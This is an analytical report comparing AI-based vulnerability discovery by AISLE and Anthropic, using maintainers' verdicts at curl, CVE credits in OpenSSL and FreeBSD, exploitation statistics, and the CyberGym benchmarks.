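Fort thinks a specialised firm's lasting advantage is its system. He compares finding flaws to looking for lost keys in an enormous building. A genius might guess where they are, but a hundred competent people checking every room will also find them, at lower cost. The hundred people stand for cheap models, and the system tells them where to look and checks what they find.

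Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. It says Mythos's strength in security is "a direct result" of its general skill at understanding and changing complex software. If that is right, each new model will be better at security even without a special system, and much of the scaffold will become unnecessary.

The weakness in Fort's analogy is that a lab can also send out a hundred searchers. Anthropic already does this with Mythos, using a scaffold that Fort considers much like AISLE's, and the price cut makes each copy cheaper to run. A specialised firm's system won't be enough to keep it ahead of a lab that can build nearly the same one.

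Prompts that tell a model what to look for are probably the easiest part of a security firm's system to replace. The briefings in HoF-Bench helped cheap models only slightly, and a better model may not need one. Validators should stay useful for longer, because retrieving a planted secret string proves a break-in regardless of how capable the model is.

Permission to run inside a customer's network is even harder for a better model to replace. A defence ministry that can't connect to Anthropic's servers can't use the next Mythos, however good it is. Such customers are probably AISLE's safest market, and would remain so until a frontier lab agrees to install its best models on customers' own machines.

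## How software maintainers check reported flaws

AISLE and Anthropic both publish lists of flaws found by the systems they sell. The maintainers of the affected software have less reason to overstate how well those systems work, and they already have to judge every report, so their verdicts are some of the best evidence available.

### Why a maintainer's verdict carries weight

Maintainers know what their program is meant to do, which a scanner can only infer. They also bear the consequences of a wrong judgment, since accepting a false report wastes their time on an unneeded fix and advisory, and rejecting a real flaw leaves their users exposed. They usually have no financial interest in the company that sent the report.

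Maintainers aren't completely neutral. The curl project benefits from AISLE, whose staff have written dozens of changes to it, and from Anthropic, which scans it for free. Workload is probably a bigger source of bias. Every accepted vulnerability needs a CVE, an advisory and research into which versions it affects, which gives an exhausted team a reason to call a borderline case an ordinary bug.

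Two things limit this bias at curl. The CVE system has an appeals process, and Stenberg expects that someone else would assign a CVE to a real vulnerability if curl refused to. The team also now assesses most reports in public, where anyone can argue for a different verdict. It labels each new report ASSESS and later changes the label to NONE, LOW or MEDIUM.

### From report to credit

Maintainers start by trying to reproduce the problem. A good report includes a reproducer, a script or small program that triggers the flaw on the maintainer's own machine. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but AI models now often produce good ones. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says a report with a real exploit is "basically job done" because an engineer can verify it right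 away. The report of the serious memory flaw that curl disclosed in October included a complete test environment, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

The maintainers then decide whether the flaw crosses a security boundary, meaning it lets someone do something the software is supposed to prevent. One flaw AISLE found in libcurl, the version of curl that other programs include, clearly did. A program can use a certificate to prove its identity to a server. If the program switched to a different certificate, libcurl could keep using the old connection, so the server would still treat the program as the previous user.

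Many reports fail at this step. Some describe behaviour the documentation already warns about, and others depend on a sequence of options that no real program is likely to use. Stenberg says that AI models keep producing such sequences and that the people running the models are eager to call every small discrepancy a vulnerability.

Severity depends on how likely an attack is to work and how much damage it would do. The October flaw allowed a takeover, but curl rated it HIGH rather than CRITICAL because a crash was the most likely result. For a takeover, the victim had to upload about 135 kilobytes to the malicious server, and the attacker had to predict a memory layout that varies between systems and fit the attack code into about 23 bytes.

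The team then writes or adapts a fix, and the public record names the finder. curl's entry for the certificate flaw credits Joshua Rogers of AISLE with the discovery and the fix.

### How curl judged several tools

The same small team at curl has judged reports from AISLE, ZeroPath, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the project unusually useful for comparing them. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that by May 2026, AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Stenberg estimated that their findings included "probably a dozen or more" CVEs, but did not say how many came from each tool. AISLE claims five CVEs and 24 other fixes from the months before curl ended its paid bug bounty.

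The first Mythos scan of curl followed on 6 May. Stenberg had been promised access to the model, but somebody else ran the scan and sent him the report. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, with a severity of LOW. Of the other four, three described limitations already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug.

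On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. ZeroPath had nothing to report either. AISLE then scanned the whole codebase, and the next day Stenberg posted the score as Mythos 0, AISLE 29. Six of AISLE's findings became CVEs, all rated LOW. AISLE says one finding was a false positive and the rest were valid minor bugs.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the curl team its first batch on 5 November, in an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and 44 LOW. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, including the MEDIUM one, which it downgraded to LOW. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

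| Batch | Reports | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs or wrong | Confirmation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 | 21% | 10% to 38% |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 5% to 24% |

AISLE's rate is the least certain. Fort gives report dates of 26 and 27 August for three of the six CVEs, after Stenberg had counted 29 reports. AISLE may have resubmitted some findings, or there may have been more than 29 reports, which would make the rate lower. AISLE also doesn't say how many of the 29 it had called vulnerabilities. If it had labelled some as ordinary bugs, its confirmation rate would be higher.

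People may also have filtered AISLE's reports before curl saw them. Fort calls the system autonomous, but Stenberg praises findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". OSS Scanner's reports get no human review before they are sent, so the comparison may partly reflect the work of AISLE's staff.

### What the small samples allow

A 95 percent interval gives a range of long-run rates that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler methods for small samples. If maintainers accept x of n reports, the limits are:

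(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For the Mythos scan, x is 1 and n is 5. The formula becomes (2.92 ± 2.60) / 8.84, which gives limits of 0.036 and 0.624.

An interval of 4 to 62 percent is too wide to tell us much. One more acceptance would have doubled the rate to 40 percent, and one fewer would have made it zero. OSS Scanner's interval, based on 45 reports, is narrow enough to conclude that most of the flaws it reported in curl as vulnerabilities were not vulnerabilities by curl's standards.

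The samples are too small to rank the tools. AISLE's rate in August was almost twice OSS Scanner's in November, but if both had the same long-run rate, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The formula also assumes that reports succeed or fail independently. A tool that misinterprets one part of curl's documentation can produce several wrong reports, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

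### Real bugs and real vulnerabilities

OSS Scanner did much better in a test before its launch. Pogorelec reports that penetration testers examined 97 of its findings, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. Anthropic said that 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

The two results are fairly similar on whether the scanner's findings were real. The testers found a genuine problem in 96 of 97 cases, and curl found one in 41 of 45. They differ widely in how many findings counted as vulnerabilities worth reporting. The testers saw only highly rated findings from many projects, while curl received findings that the scanner had mostly rated LOW, which are the closest to the borderline between a bug and a vulnerability.

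Stenberg concludes that the reports are high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80 percent of the batch, compared with about 43 percent of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in 2026. He adds that human reporters also struggle to tell ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities.

Companies that scan their own products check the findings themselves, and one of them, Palo Alto Networks, reported more false alarms. It told Axios in May that about 30 percent of the findings from Mythos and two other frontier models were false positives. The rate fell as the company taught the models about its products, which suggests that some of the errors occurred because the models lacked information about what the software was supposed to do.

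### Whether curl is too hard a test

*curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reports that after the Mythos result, countless people repeated that curl is among the most scrutinised code in existence. If they are right, a new tool will look worse on curl than on most other code. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and each of two tools can find a random half of them. The maintainers fix the 50 flaws that the first tool finds. The second tool then finds about 25 of the remaining 50, so it looks half as good as the first. It looks even worse if the two tools tend to find the same flaws.

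When fewer real flaws remain, maintainers will also confirm a smaller share of a tool's reports if it raises as many false alarms in clean code as in buggy code. Stenberg partly accepts this objection, noting that the first AI tools had more and easier bugs to find and that Mythos may do much better on other projects.

But curl still had many flaws in May. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record, and by 17 November the team had confirmed 81 for the year. AISLE (2026) received credit for six of the 18, including one that had been in curl since March 2001. The Mythos scan missed that flaw, unless someone had fixed it before 6 May. According to its report, the scan also found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but AISLE's six included two errors in how curl handled memory it had already freed.

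The objection can't explain AISLE's August result either. AISLE searched after Mythos, ZeroPath and Codex Security had all found nothing, and it still found six vulnerabilities. Fort stresses that Stenberg published the other tools' results before AISLE began its scan, which strengthens the comparison because AISLE could not have picked a weak baseline afterwards.

Fort's score of "six to zero" doesn't show that AISLE's system would win with equal resources. Several AISLE engineers spent a lot of time on curl over about a year, and nobody has published what either side spent. The labs' zero also covers only what their tools could still find in August, after earlier scans with the same tools had led to fixes.

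AISLE's audit of curl led to 18 more CVEs in the October release, bringing its total to 35. AISLE compares that total with the single vulnerability from Mythos's first scan, although the total took months of work and the scan was one run. Still, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, confirms that no other group or individual has found as many CVEs in curl. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said he was seeing the same pattern there.

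### The most serious flaw

Anthropic's OSS Scanner found the October flaw. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September, three weeks before the service opened to the public. The flaw was serious enough that curl brought its next release forward by two weeks.

AISLE had scanned the whole codebase in late August, but this flaw is not among the six CVEs that followed. If it was already in the code, AISLE's system missed it, and so did Mythos when it reported that it could find nothing more. The other vulnerabilities fixed in October, including AISLE's 18, were less serious. A buyer who looked only at the number of accepted flaws would rank AISLE far ahead, even though Anthropic found the most serious flaw fixed that month.

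The September and November reports also show how much selection matters. In September, a person at Anthropic sent one finding with a reproducer that Stenberg calls "awesome". In November, the same service emailed 45 unchecked findings, and the team decided that 40 of them were not vulnerabilities.

### A rising threshold

Between the May scan and the November batch, the curl team gradually raised its requirements for a LOW vulnerability, so it now treats more of the unlikely or far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. This makes the two confirmation rates hard to compare. If 4 of the 36 ordinary bugs in November would have met the old requirements, OSS Scanner's rate under them would have been 9 out of 45, or 20 percent, the same as Mythos's in May.

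The team could measure the effect by reassessing a random sample of its earlier reports under the new rules, without looking at who had sent them, but it doesn't have the time. The reports are now public, so an outside researcher could do much of this work for the November batch.

### The queue behind Anthropic's public results

Maintainers see only part of what Anthropic's models find. When Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October, it said it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. It said the bottleneck was its human capacity to validate findings. By 2 November it had nearly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

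| Stage | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 rated high or critical | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The first three May figures come from Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing and cover only Mythos Preview. The November figures, from Anthropic's dashboard, cover all Claude models, so part of the growth comes from counting more models.

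Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many others. It sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without an independent check, so for 63 percent of the reports, the maintainers were the first people outside Anthropic to check whether the flaw was real.

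Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, which means only that they had replied. The 629 patches are better evidence, but a patch doesn't prove that a flaw was a vulnerability. In curl, 41 of OSS Scanner's 45 reports identified something to fix, but only five of those were vulnerabilities.

Maintainers had fixed 6 percent of the reported flaws by late May and 12 percent by November. These figures are low because projects are overloaded and some reports are recent, as well as because some reports are wrong, so they can't be used to estimate the proportion of reports that were correct.

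### What can be inferred about the unreviewed candidates

The reviewed findings show only that between 16 and 99 percent of all candidates are real. The low figure assumes that all 31,590 unreviewed candidates are false, and the high figure assumes that they are all real. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the unreviewed candidates, and the reviewed findings can't justify one because they were chosen for their apparent severity.

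The November batch from curl is a rare set of findings that no person had selected. If the unreviewed candidates resembled that batch, about 28,800 would describe a real defect, but only about 3,500 would be vulnerabilities. The actual numbers could be lower, because OSS Scanner may discard many raw candidates before it sends a report, or higher, because most projects have had less scrutiny than curl and probably contain more serious flaws.

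The queue also contains duplicates. Several of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, and Anthropic says this was partly because it found that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates. Nobody knows how many duplicates remain among the candidates.

A random sample would give a much better estimate of the share of candidates that are real flaws. If outside reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen candidates, about 6 percent of the number they have already reviewed, they could estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points. Anthropic has a good reason to start with the most severe flaws, though, since fixing those first protects the most users.

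At the recent pace of about 1,000 reviews a month, clearing the backlog of unreviewed findings would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new. OSS Scanner avoids the wait by sending unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. These findings carry no 90-day disclosure deadline, so maintainers can work through them at their own pace. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

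### What the reports cost volunteers

In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports. AISLE, which dates the decision to late 2025, says poor AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the team. Such reports described flaws that didn't exist, and each one took time to disprove. OpenSSL had the same experience. Arapov calls the AI reports from around April 2025 "appalling", but says Anthropic's are as good as reports from people, and sometimes better.

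Stenberg says worthless reports to curl have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Ending the rewards may have helped by removing the incentive to submit guesses. Better models must also have played a part, since people now use AI for every report curl receives and the reports are mostly accurate. The two changes came so close together that it is unclear from curl's experience which mattered more. People kept submitting reports after the rewards ended, and hundreds arrived within a few months.

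Accurate reports are harder to deal with than worthless ones because the team has to fix a real bug, not just disprove the report and close it. OSS Scanner's 45 reports gave curl 41 problems to solve, about eight for each vulnerability. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of them were still open, and nobody had looked at the 23 ordinary bugs the scanner had listed separately.

Stenberg spread the 45 reports over several days to ease the load on the team. Many included a suggested patch, and a few of these patches were almost exactly right. More often, somebody had to work through the report and write the fix. AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive, and Stenberg would like each one to begin with a short explanation written by a person.

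Each fix can lead to more reports. When curl announces new CVEs, researchers feed the fixes to their AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby. This makes curl safer but adds work for a project that, according to AISLE, has one full-time developer and otherwise relies on volunteers.

Many of the new bugs have never caused a user problems. People usually report problems they have run into, whereas a model finds cases that could go wrong in theory. Stenberg still thinks curl can't ignore AI-generated reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities. He is less sure about OSS Scanner, and says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

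## Counting credited vulnerabilities and ranking the finders

Maintainers who accept a vulnerability report usually publish the finder's name. Anyone can count these credits, and AISLE has used them to compare itself with Anthropic. In June 2026 Fort wrote that AISLE had found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three OpenSSL releases. AISLE had five credits to Anthropic's one in the April release, and each company had three in FreeBSD. The projects' records largely match his figures, but they also show that Anthropic was well ahead in OpenSSL's next release, which came out shortly before his article.

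### How a name gets into the record

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVEs and publish the records. OpenSSL and curl do this for their own code, but other authorities, including the attack-tracking company VulnCheck, also cover software they didn't write. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had published 34 of the 495 CVEs it newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. A CVE can therefore be treated as a maintainer's judgement only after checking who assigned it.

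Credits vary in style. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* (2026) mostly names people and their employers, but it also credits a pseudonym, Fuzz0x, and a whole company, Amazon Web Services. One entry from September names the person who fixed the flaw but not the person who found it. People who report the same flaw separately share the credit. Abhinav Agarwal reported one timing flaw on 2 May 2026 and Feng Xue reported it on 6 June, and the credit line names both.

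Credits rarely name the tool used to find a vulnerability. Anthropic's OpenSSL credits read "Alex Gaynor (Anthropic)", so Fort can only guess that Gaynor used Mythos. An exception is a flaw that OpenSSL credits to Thai Duong of the security firm Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Whether to count that flaw for Anthropic is a matter of judgement.

FreeBSD's security advisories show that credits can omit the use of AI. On 14 April 2026 Colin Percival, who leads FreeBSD's release engineering team, asked researchers to disclose when they use AI. He later wrote that AI had found the issues behind six of April's eight advisories. In the credits that Fort copied from those advisories, two name Claude and three name AISLE. The sixth must be one of the remaining three, whose credits don't mention AI.

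### From a company's post to the project's entry

A reader can check a claim by taking the CVE number from the company's post, finding it on the project's own list and comparing the details. For example, AISLE and Anthropic both found CVE-2026-28386. On certain Intel-compatible processors, this flaw could make OpenSSL read up to 15 bytes past the end of its data during one kind of encryption, which might crash the program.

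Fort writes in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE reported this flaw on 6 January 2026 and wrote the fix that OpenSSL used, and that Gaynor reported it independently on 10 March, 63 days later. Fort also writes that OpenSSL rated the flaw Low, but the US National Vulnerability Database gave it a CVSS score of 9.1, which counts as Critical.

OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* (2026) confirms the Low rating and the shared discovery, which it credits to Fort and Pavel Kohout of AISLE and to Gaynor. It also lists all three as developers of the fix, whereas Fort presents Anthropic only as a co-reporter. Gaynor may have contributed to the fix, or someone may have copied the list of finders into the field for developers.

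Fort says the two report dates are in OpenSSL's advisory, the longer notice that accompanies a release. Such advisories do include report dates. The June advisory, for example, gives 27 April as the date Duong reported his flaw, according to a forwarded copy from OpenSSL.

AISLE's 63-day lead in reporting doesn't show whose system was better. AISLE had been finding flaws in OpenSSL since August 2025. If Anthropic began looking at this code only in early 2026, the lead could come entirely from AISLE's earlier start.

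The choice between the two severity ratings affects any count of serious finds. This flaw affected only one version series of OpenSSL, and OpenSSL's maintainers considered an attack unlikely to work, but a vendor using the database's score could advertise it as a critical vulnerability.

### The OpenSSL tally

Fort's total of 23 is one too high. His post on the 20 zero-days says AISLE found three of four vulnerabilities in the September 2025 release, but OpenSSL disclosed only three that day, and AISLE found all of them. The fourth was found at Red Hat and published in May. OpenSSL therefore announced 22 vulnerabilities in the three releases. The total is 23 only if one adds a flaw that OpenSSL published separately in March 2026 and fixed in April.

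AISLE's 20 credits are genuine, though it shares four with other finders. OpenSSL rated one of the 20 vulnerabilities High, three Moderate and 16 Low. Fort's claim that AISLE wrote ten of the fixes is also correct, although OpenSSL credits four of those fixes jointly to AISLE and outside contributors.

The table extends the count to 17 November 2026, the date of the latest entries. Numbers in brackets show how many of its credits each company shares with outside finders.

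| Published | Vulnerabilities | AISLE | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 | 3 (0) | 0 |
| January 2026 | 12 | 12 (1) | 0 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 5 (3) | 1 (1) |
| June 2026 | 18 | 2 (1) | 7 (2) |
| August to November 2026 | 31 | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Total | 71 | 23 (6) | 8 (3) |

The June total comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI*. OpenSSL's lists for versions 3.5 and 3.6 name the finders of 17 of those 18 flaws. The last row covers only flaws that affect version 3.5, so either company could have a few more credits than the table shows. For example, both of AISLE's June credits are on the 3.6 list but not the 3.5 list.

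Anthropic did much better in June than in April. Gaynor received seven credits, five of them unshared, while AISLE received two. Duong, working with Claude, found the only flaw in the release that OpenSSL is known to have rated High. Fort's article discusses the government order of 12 June, so it came out at least three days after OpenSSL's 9 June release. Yet it presents April as the release in which both companies were active, and its OpenSSL comparison stops there. With June included, AISLE would still have led by 22 credits to 8 over four releases, but readers would not have come away with a score of five to one.

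After June both companies have almost no credits. AISLE shares credit for one of the 31 vulnerabilities published from August to November, and Anthropic has none. The security consultancy Trail of Bits has nine credits, some shared, and Bhabani Sankar Das, listed without an employer, has seven. OpenSSL doesn't say what tools the finders used, so some of these finds may have come from Claude or GPT models.

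The drop doesn't show that either system got worse. AISLE may have moved on to other projects, since it announced new finds in the video library FFmpeg, the network analyser Wireshark and curl during those months. Both companies may also have found most of what their systems can detect in OpenSSL, or they may have reported flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

### The FreeBSD tie

Fort's table credits three of the eight FreeBSD advisories published in April to Joshua Rogers of AISLE and two to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Fort brings the count to three each by including the network file sharing flaw that Anthropic had showcased, which FreeBSD announced on 26 March. He acknowledges that AISLE would otherwise have led by three to two.

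AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three flaws, but the flaws were rather different. The most serious of AISLE's let an attacker on the local network run commands with full privileges by setting up a fake version of the server that assigns network addresses. The attacker's text ended up in a settings file, which the victim's machine read again after a restart. The flaw Anthropic showcased also let an attacker take over a machine remotely, and Mythos built a working exploit for it. Anthropic's other two flaws were in the kernel.

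The comparison covers only nine of the year's advisories, numbers 8 and 10 to 17. By 25 August the numbering had reached 57, according to FreeBSD's *August 2026 Archives by author* (2026). The tie therefore describes a few weeks in spring and doesn't show how the finders rank for the whole year. AISLE said it had more than ten further FreeBSD findings awaiting disclosure.

Fort considers it extremely unlikely that Mythos had already found AISLE's three flaws. He argues that when both companies found the same OpenSSL flaw, the project credited both, whereas here FreeBSD named only AISLE. This is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't reported the three flaws, but much weaker evidence that Mythos hadn't found them, because they may have been in Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed candidates. The difference matters for a claim about which system is better at finding flaws, though it hardly matters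 to defenders, since a flaw awaiting review doesn't get fixed.

### What the credits leave out

A credit proves that somebody found a flaw and that whoever assigned the CVE accepted it. It doesn't show how much work the find took. Suppose a specialised firm earns 20 credits and a lab earns 10, with these invented costs:

| | Specialised firm | Lab | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | 20 | 10 | Firm |
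| Total cost | $400,000 | $100,000 | |
| Code searched | 1 million lines | 5 million lines | |
| Credits per $100,000 | 5 | 10 | Lab |
| Credits per million lines | 20 | 2 | Firm |

The firm finds more flaws in total and ten times as many in the same amount of code, but the lab finds twice as many for the same money. A company with one critical product might prefer the firm, which searches a small amount of code thoroughly, while one that depends on hundreds of programs and has a small budget might prefer the lab.

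Even these rates can mislead, because the lab's five million lines may have contained fewer flaws. The cost per flaw also tends to rise as a search continues, because searchers find the easy flaws first, so the lab might not find another ten for its next $100,000. Neither OpenSSL's credits nor Fort's posts give the cost or the amount of code searched, so nobody can calculate these rates for the real comparison.

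Credits per named person are a poor measure of effort. OpenSSL's credits list eight AISLE researchers but only one person from Anthropic, so dividing by the people named gives AISLE about 2.9 credits per person and Anthropic 8, which would reverse their ranking. This calculation leaves out everyone who built the systems or reviewed findings without being named, and the eight AISLE researchers may have spent very different amounts of time on OpenSSL.

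Disclosure takes time, so public credits lag behind discoveries. OpenSSL took 91 days after AISLE's report to publish the flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both found. Amazon Web Services waited 99 days for one of its reports to become public. Fort acknowledges that both AISLE and Anthropic may have private findings missing from public counts.

A simple count also gives a minor flaw the same weight as a major one. From September 2025 to November 2026, the OpenSSL lists contain three flaws rated High. AISLE found one, Duong found one with Claude, and Laurent Gaffie of the security firm Secorizon found the third. Among these flaws, AISLE's lead of 23 to 8 over Anthropic becomes a tie at one each if Anthropic gets credit for Duong's find, or one to nil if it doesn't. Three flaws are too few to rank anyone, but a buyer worried about serious attacks would learn more from reading those three entries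 than from the totals.

Some of the most useful work earns no credit, because a flaw caught before release doesn't get a CVE. Fort says OpenSSL's maintainers use AISLE's system to check proposed changes, and that in 2025 this stopped several vulnerabilities from reaching a release. If those checks work well, they will also lower AISLE's count by leaving fewer new flaws for it to find later.

### The Berkeley coverage map

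The Berkeley Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California tries to count such finds across all software. Simecek and colleagues describe its Agentic Vulnerability Coverage Map, by Corban Villa and three others, as a daily census of CVEs attributed to AI agents from many companies. The map also tracks which kinds of flaw these agents are getting better or worse at finding. An academic census has an advantage over AISLE's comparison because the people counting aren't selling one of the systems.

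The map ranks finders in eight categories based on public CVE data. In June 2026 Fort reported that AISLE led three of them:

- the total number of confirmed vulnerabilities
- the variety of vulnerability types found
- coverage of the most dangerous types, as listed by MITRE, the organisation that maintains the catalogue

He wrote that Anthropic and Google each led one category, which leaves three for other finders or ties. He didn't name the remaining five categories. The map changes daily, so a lead in June is weak evidence of who will lead in December.

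AISLE's three first places are also less impressive than three separate wins, because the categories overlap. A finder with more CVEs will usually cover more types of flaw, including more of the dangerous ones. AISLE's range of targets would also produce a variety of flaws even if its system were no better than a rival's. By July, its own list contained 287 CVEs across 78 projects, from encryption libraries to web applications. Fort counts 38 CVEs in OpenEMR, a medical records program, and a total gives each of them the same weight as a flaw in OpenSSL.

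Any such census needs a rule for deciding when an AI system found a flaw. Neither Fort nor Simecek and colleagues explain Berkeley's rule, but OpenSSL's June release shows how much the choice could matter. Among the 17 flaws whose finders appear on the two lists, only Duong's would count if the credit had to name an AI tool, a rule that would favour companies that advertise their use of AI. Also counting everyone from Anthropic and AISLE would bring the total to ten, but could include flaws that people at those companies found by hand. Asking the finders could add more, since independent researchers may use the same models without mentioning them.

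### How many of the flaws attackers use

Garrity asked whether attackers were using the flaws that AI had found. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), he combined Berkeley's data with his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, then checked the resulting 1,061 vulnerabilities against VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3 percent, including flaws in Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing program Ghost.

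That is close to the general rate. VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its catalogue in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of all CVEs published in that period. Garrity concludes that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be exploited than others.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the 495 include 148 flaws whose CVEs were more than a year old when evidence of exploitation appeared, whereas flaws found by AI agents are mostly recent. Leaving out those 148 lowers the general rate to about 1.0 percent. Only 14 of the AI-attributed flaws were exploited, so the 95 percent interval for their exploitation rate is wide, from 0.8 to 2.2 percent. The data are therefore consistent with Garrity's conclusion, but also with AI-attributed flaws being exploited at twice the rate of other recent flaws.

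Garrity is harsher about Anthropic, calling the abilities of frontier models "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". He points out that the company reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, but that only 126 had become published CVEs and attackers had used only one. Those 126 CVEs are 0.5 percent of all the findings, most of which were unreviewed candidates, and about 8 percent of the 1,596 reports that maintainers had received by late May.

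Low exploitation could have several causes, and they have very different implications for the value of AI discovery.

Successful patching may explain why few newly found flaws are exploited. Maintainers usually release a fix when they publish a CVE, so a careful user can install it before an attacker has built an exploit. Companies also find many flaws in their own products. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that Google's own staff reported most of the flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update. If patching is the main cause of low exploitation, AI discovery is working as its sellers promise.

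Evidence of an attack often appears long after the CVE is published. VulnCheck added 304 of the 495 exploited flaws (61 percent) to its catalogue more than a month after publication. Glasswing and Daybreak had only begun that spring, so many of the flaws they helped find had been public for only a few weeks when the study period ended. Some attacks also go unnoticed. The vulnerable machines that VulnCheck runs to detect attackers recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws.

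Credited vulnerabilities may be of little importance to attackers. A third of the exploited vulnerabilities were in content management systems, the programs that run websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons. AISLE and Anthropic have built their reputations partly on finding flaws in heavily tested infrastructure code, where most new finds are minor. Of AISLE's 23 OpenSSL credits, 18 are for flaws rated Low, and many of those can be exploited only when the software has unusual settings.

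Garrity favours the first explanation but accepts that delay makes it too early to be sure. The number of published CVEs grew by 45 percent from the previous half-year and the number of exploited ones by 10 percent, a pattern that all three explanations would produce. Epoch AI's count of serious CVEs doesn't help distinguish between them either, because it covers flaws and not attacks.

Checking the same 1,061 vulnerabilities again in mid-2027 would help explain the low figure. If many more turned out to have been exploited, delay would account for much of it. If the number stayed near 14, researchers could compare the flaws with others of the same severity in equally popular software. A lower exploitation rate among the AI-found flaws would point to fast patching, while a similar rate would suggest that attackers had little use for flaws of that kind, whoever found them.

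## Benchmarks and outside evaluators

Counts of credited vulnerabilities don't show how hard each company searched. A benchmark gives every system the same tasks, checks the results against known answers and can set the same budget for everyone. If one system solves 80 of 100 tasks and another solves 60, the first can't have scored higher by picking easier code. But because a benchmark needs known answers, it can only include flaws that somebody has already found or planted.

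### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) turns 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects into a test that several AI developers, including Anthropic, now use. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code from just before the fix, a runnable copy of the program, and a description with a median length of 24 words. It must create an input, such as a malformed image file, that triggers the flaw.

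The scoring program runs the agent's input on two versions of the software, one flawed and one fixed. The agent succeeds if the input crashes the flawed version but not the fixed one. An input that crashes both either triggers a different flaw or shows that the fix is incomplete. Agents produced 759 such inputs in the original tests, and the researchers used them to find nine unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete fixes.

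CyberGym's descriptions of vulnerabilities spare the agent much of the search. In one task, the description names the faulty function and identifies which part of an image file must be shorter than 5 bytes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved about 9.4 percent of the tasks with descriptions and 3.5 percent without them. CyberGym does not penalise failed attempts, so its scores do not reflect false alarms. It also covers only memory errors, nearly all in C and C++ code, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can find website flaws or missing access checks.

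Wang and colleagues consider CyberGym a reliable guide to real ability. They ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them vulnerability descriptions, and confirmed 7 zero-days found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. GPT-5 also had the higher CyberGym score, but two models are too few to establish that the scores predict zero-day discovery in general.

### The same kind of flaw without a description

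*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) does not give the agent a description of the flaw. Its 920 tasks also come from OSS-Fuzz. The agent has to find a flaw, crash the program with it and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's own tests. Any real flaw counts, but the researchers also record whether the patch fixes the intended one. In an easier version, the agent starts with an input that crashes the program and only has to write the patch.

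| Model | Spending limit per task | Patched when given the crash | Found and patched any flaw | Also fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $10 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $10 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $10 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

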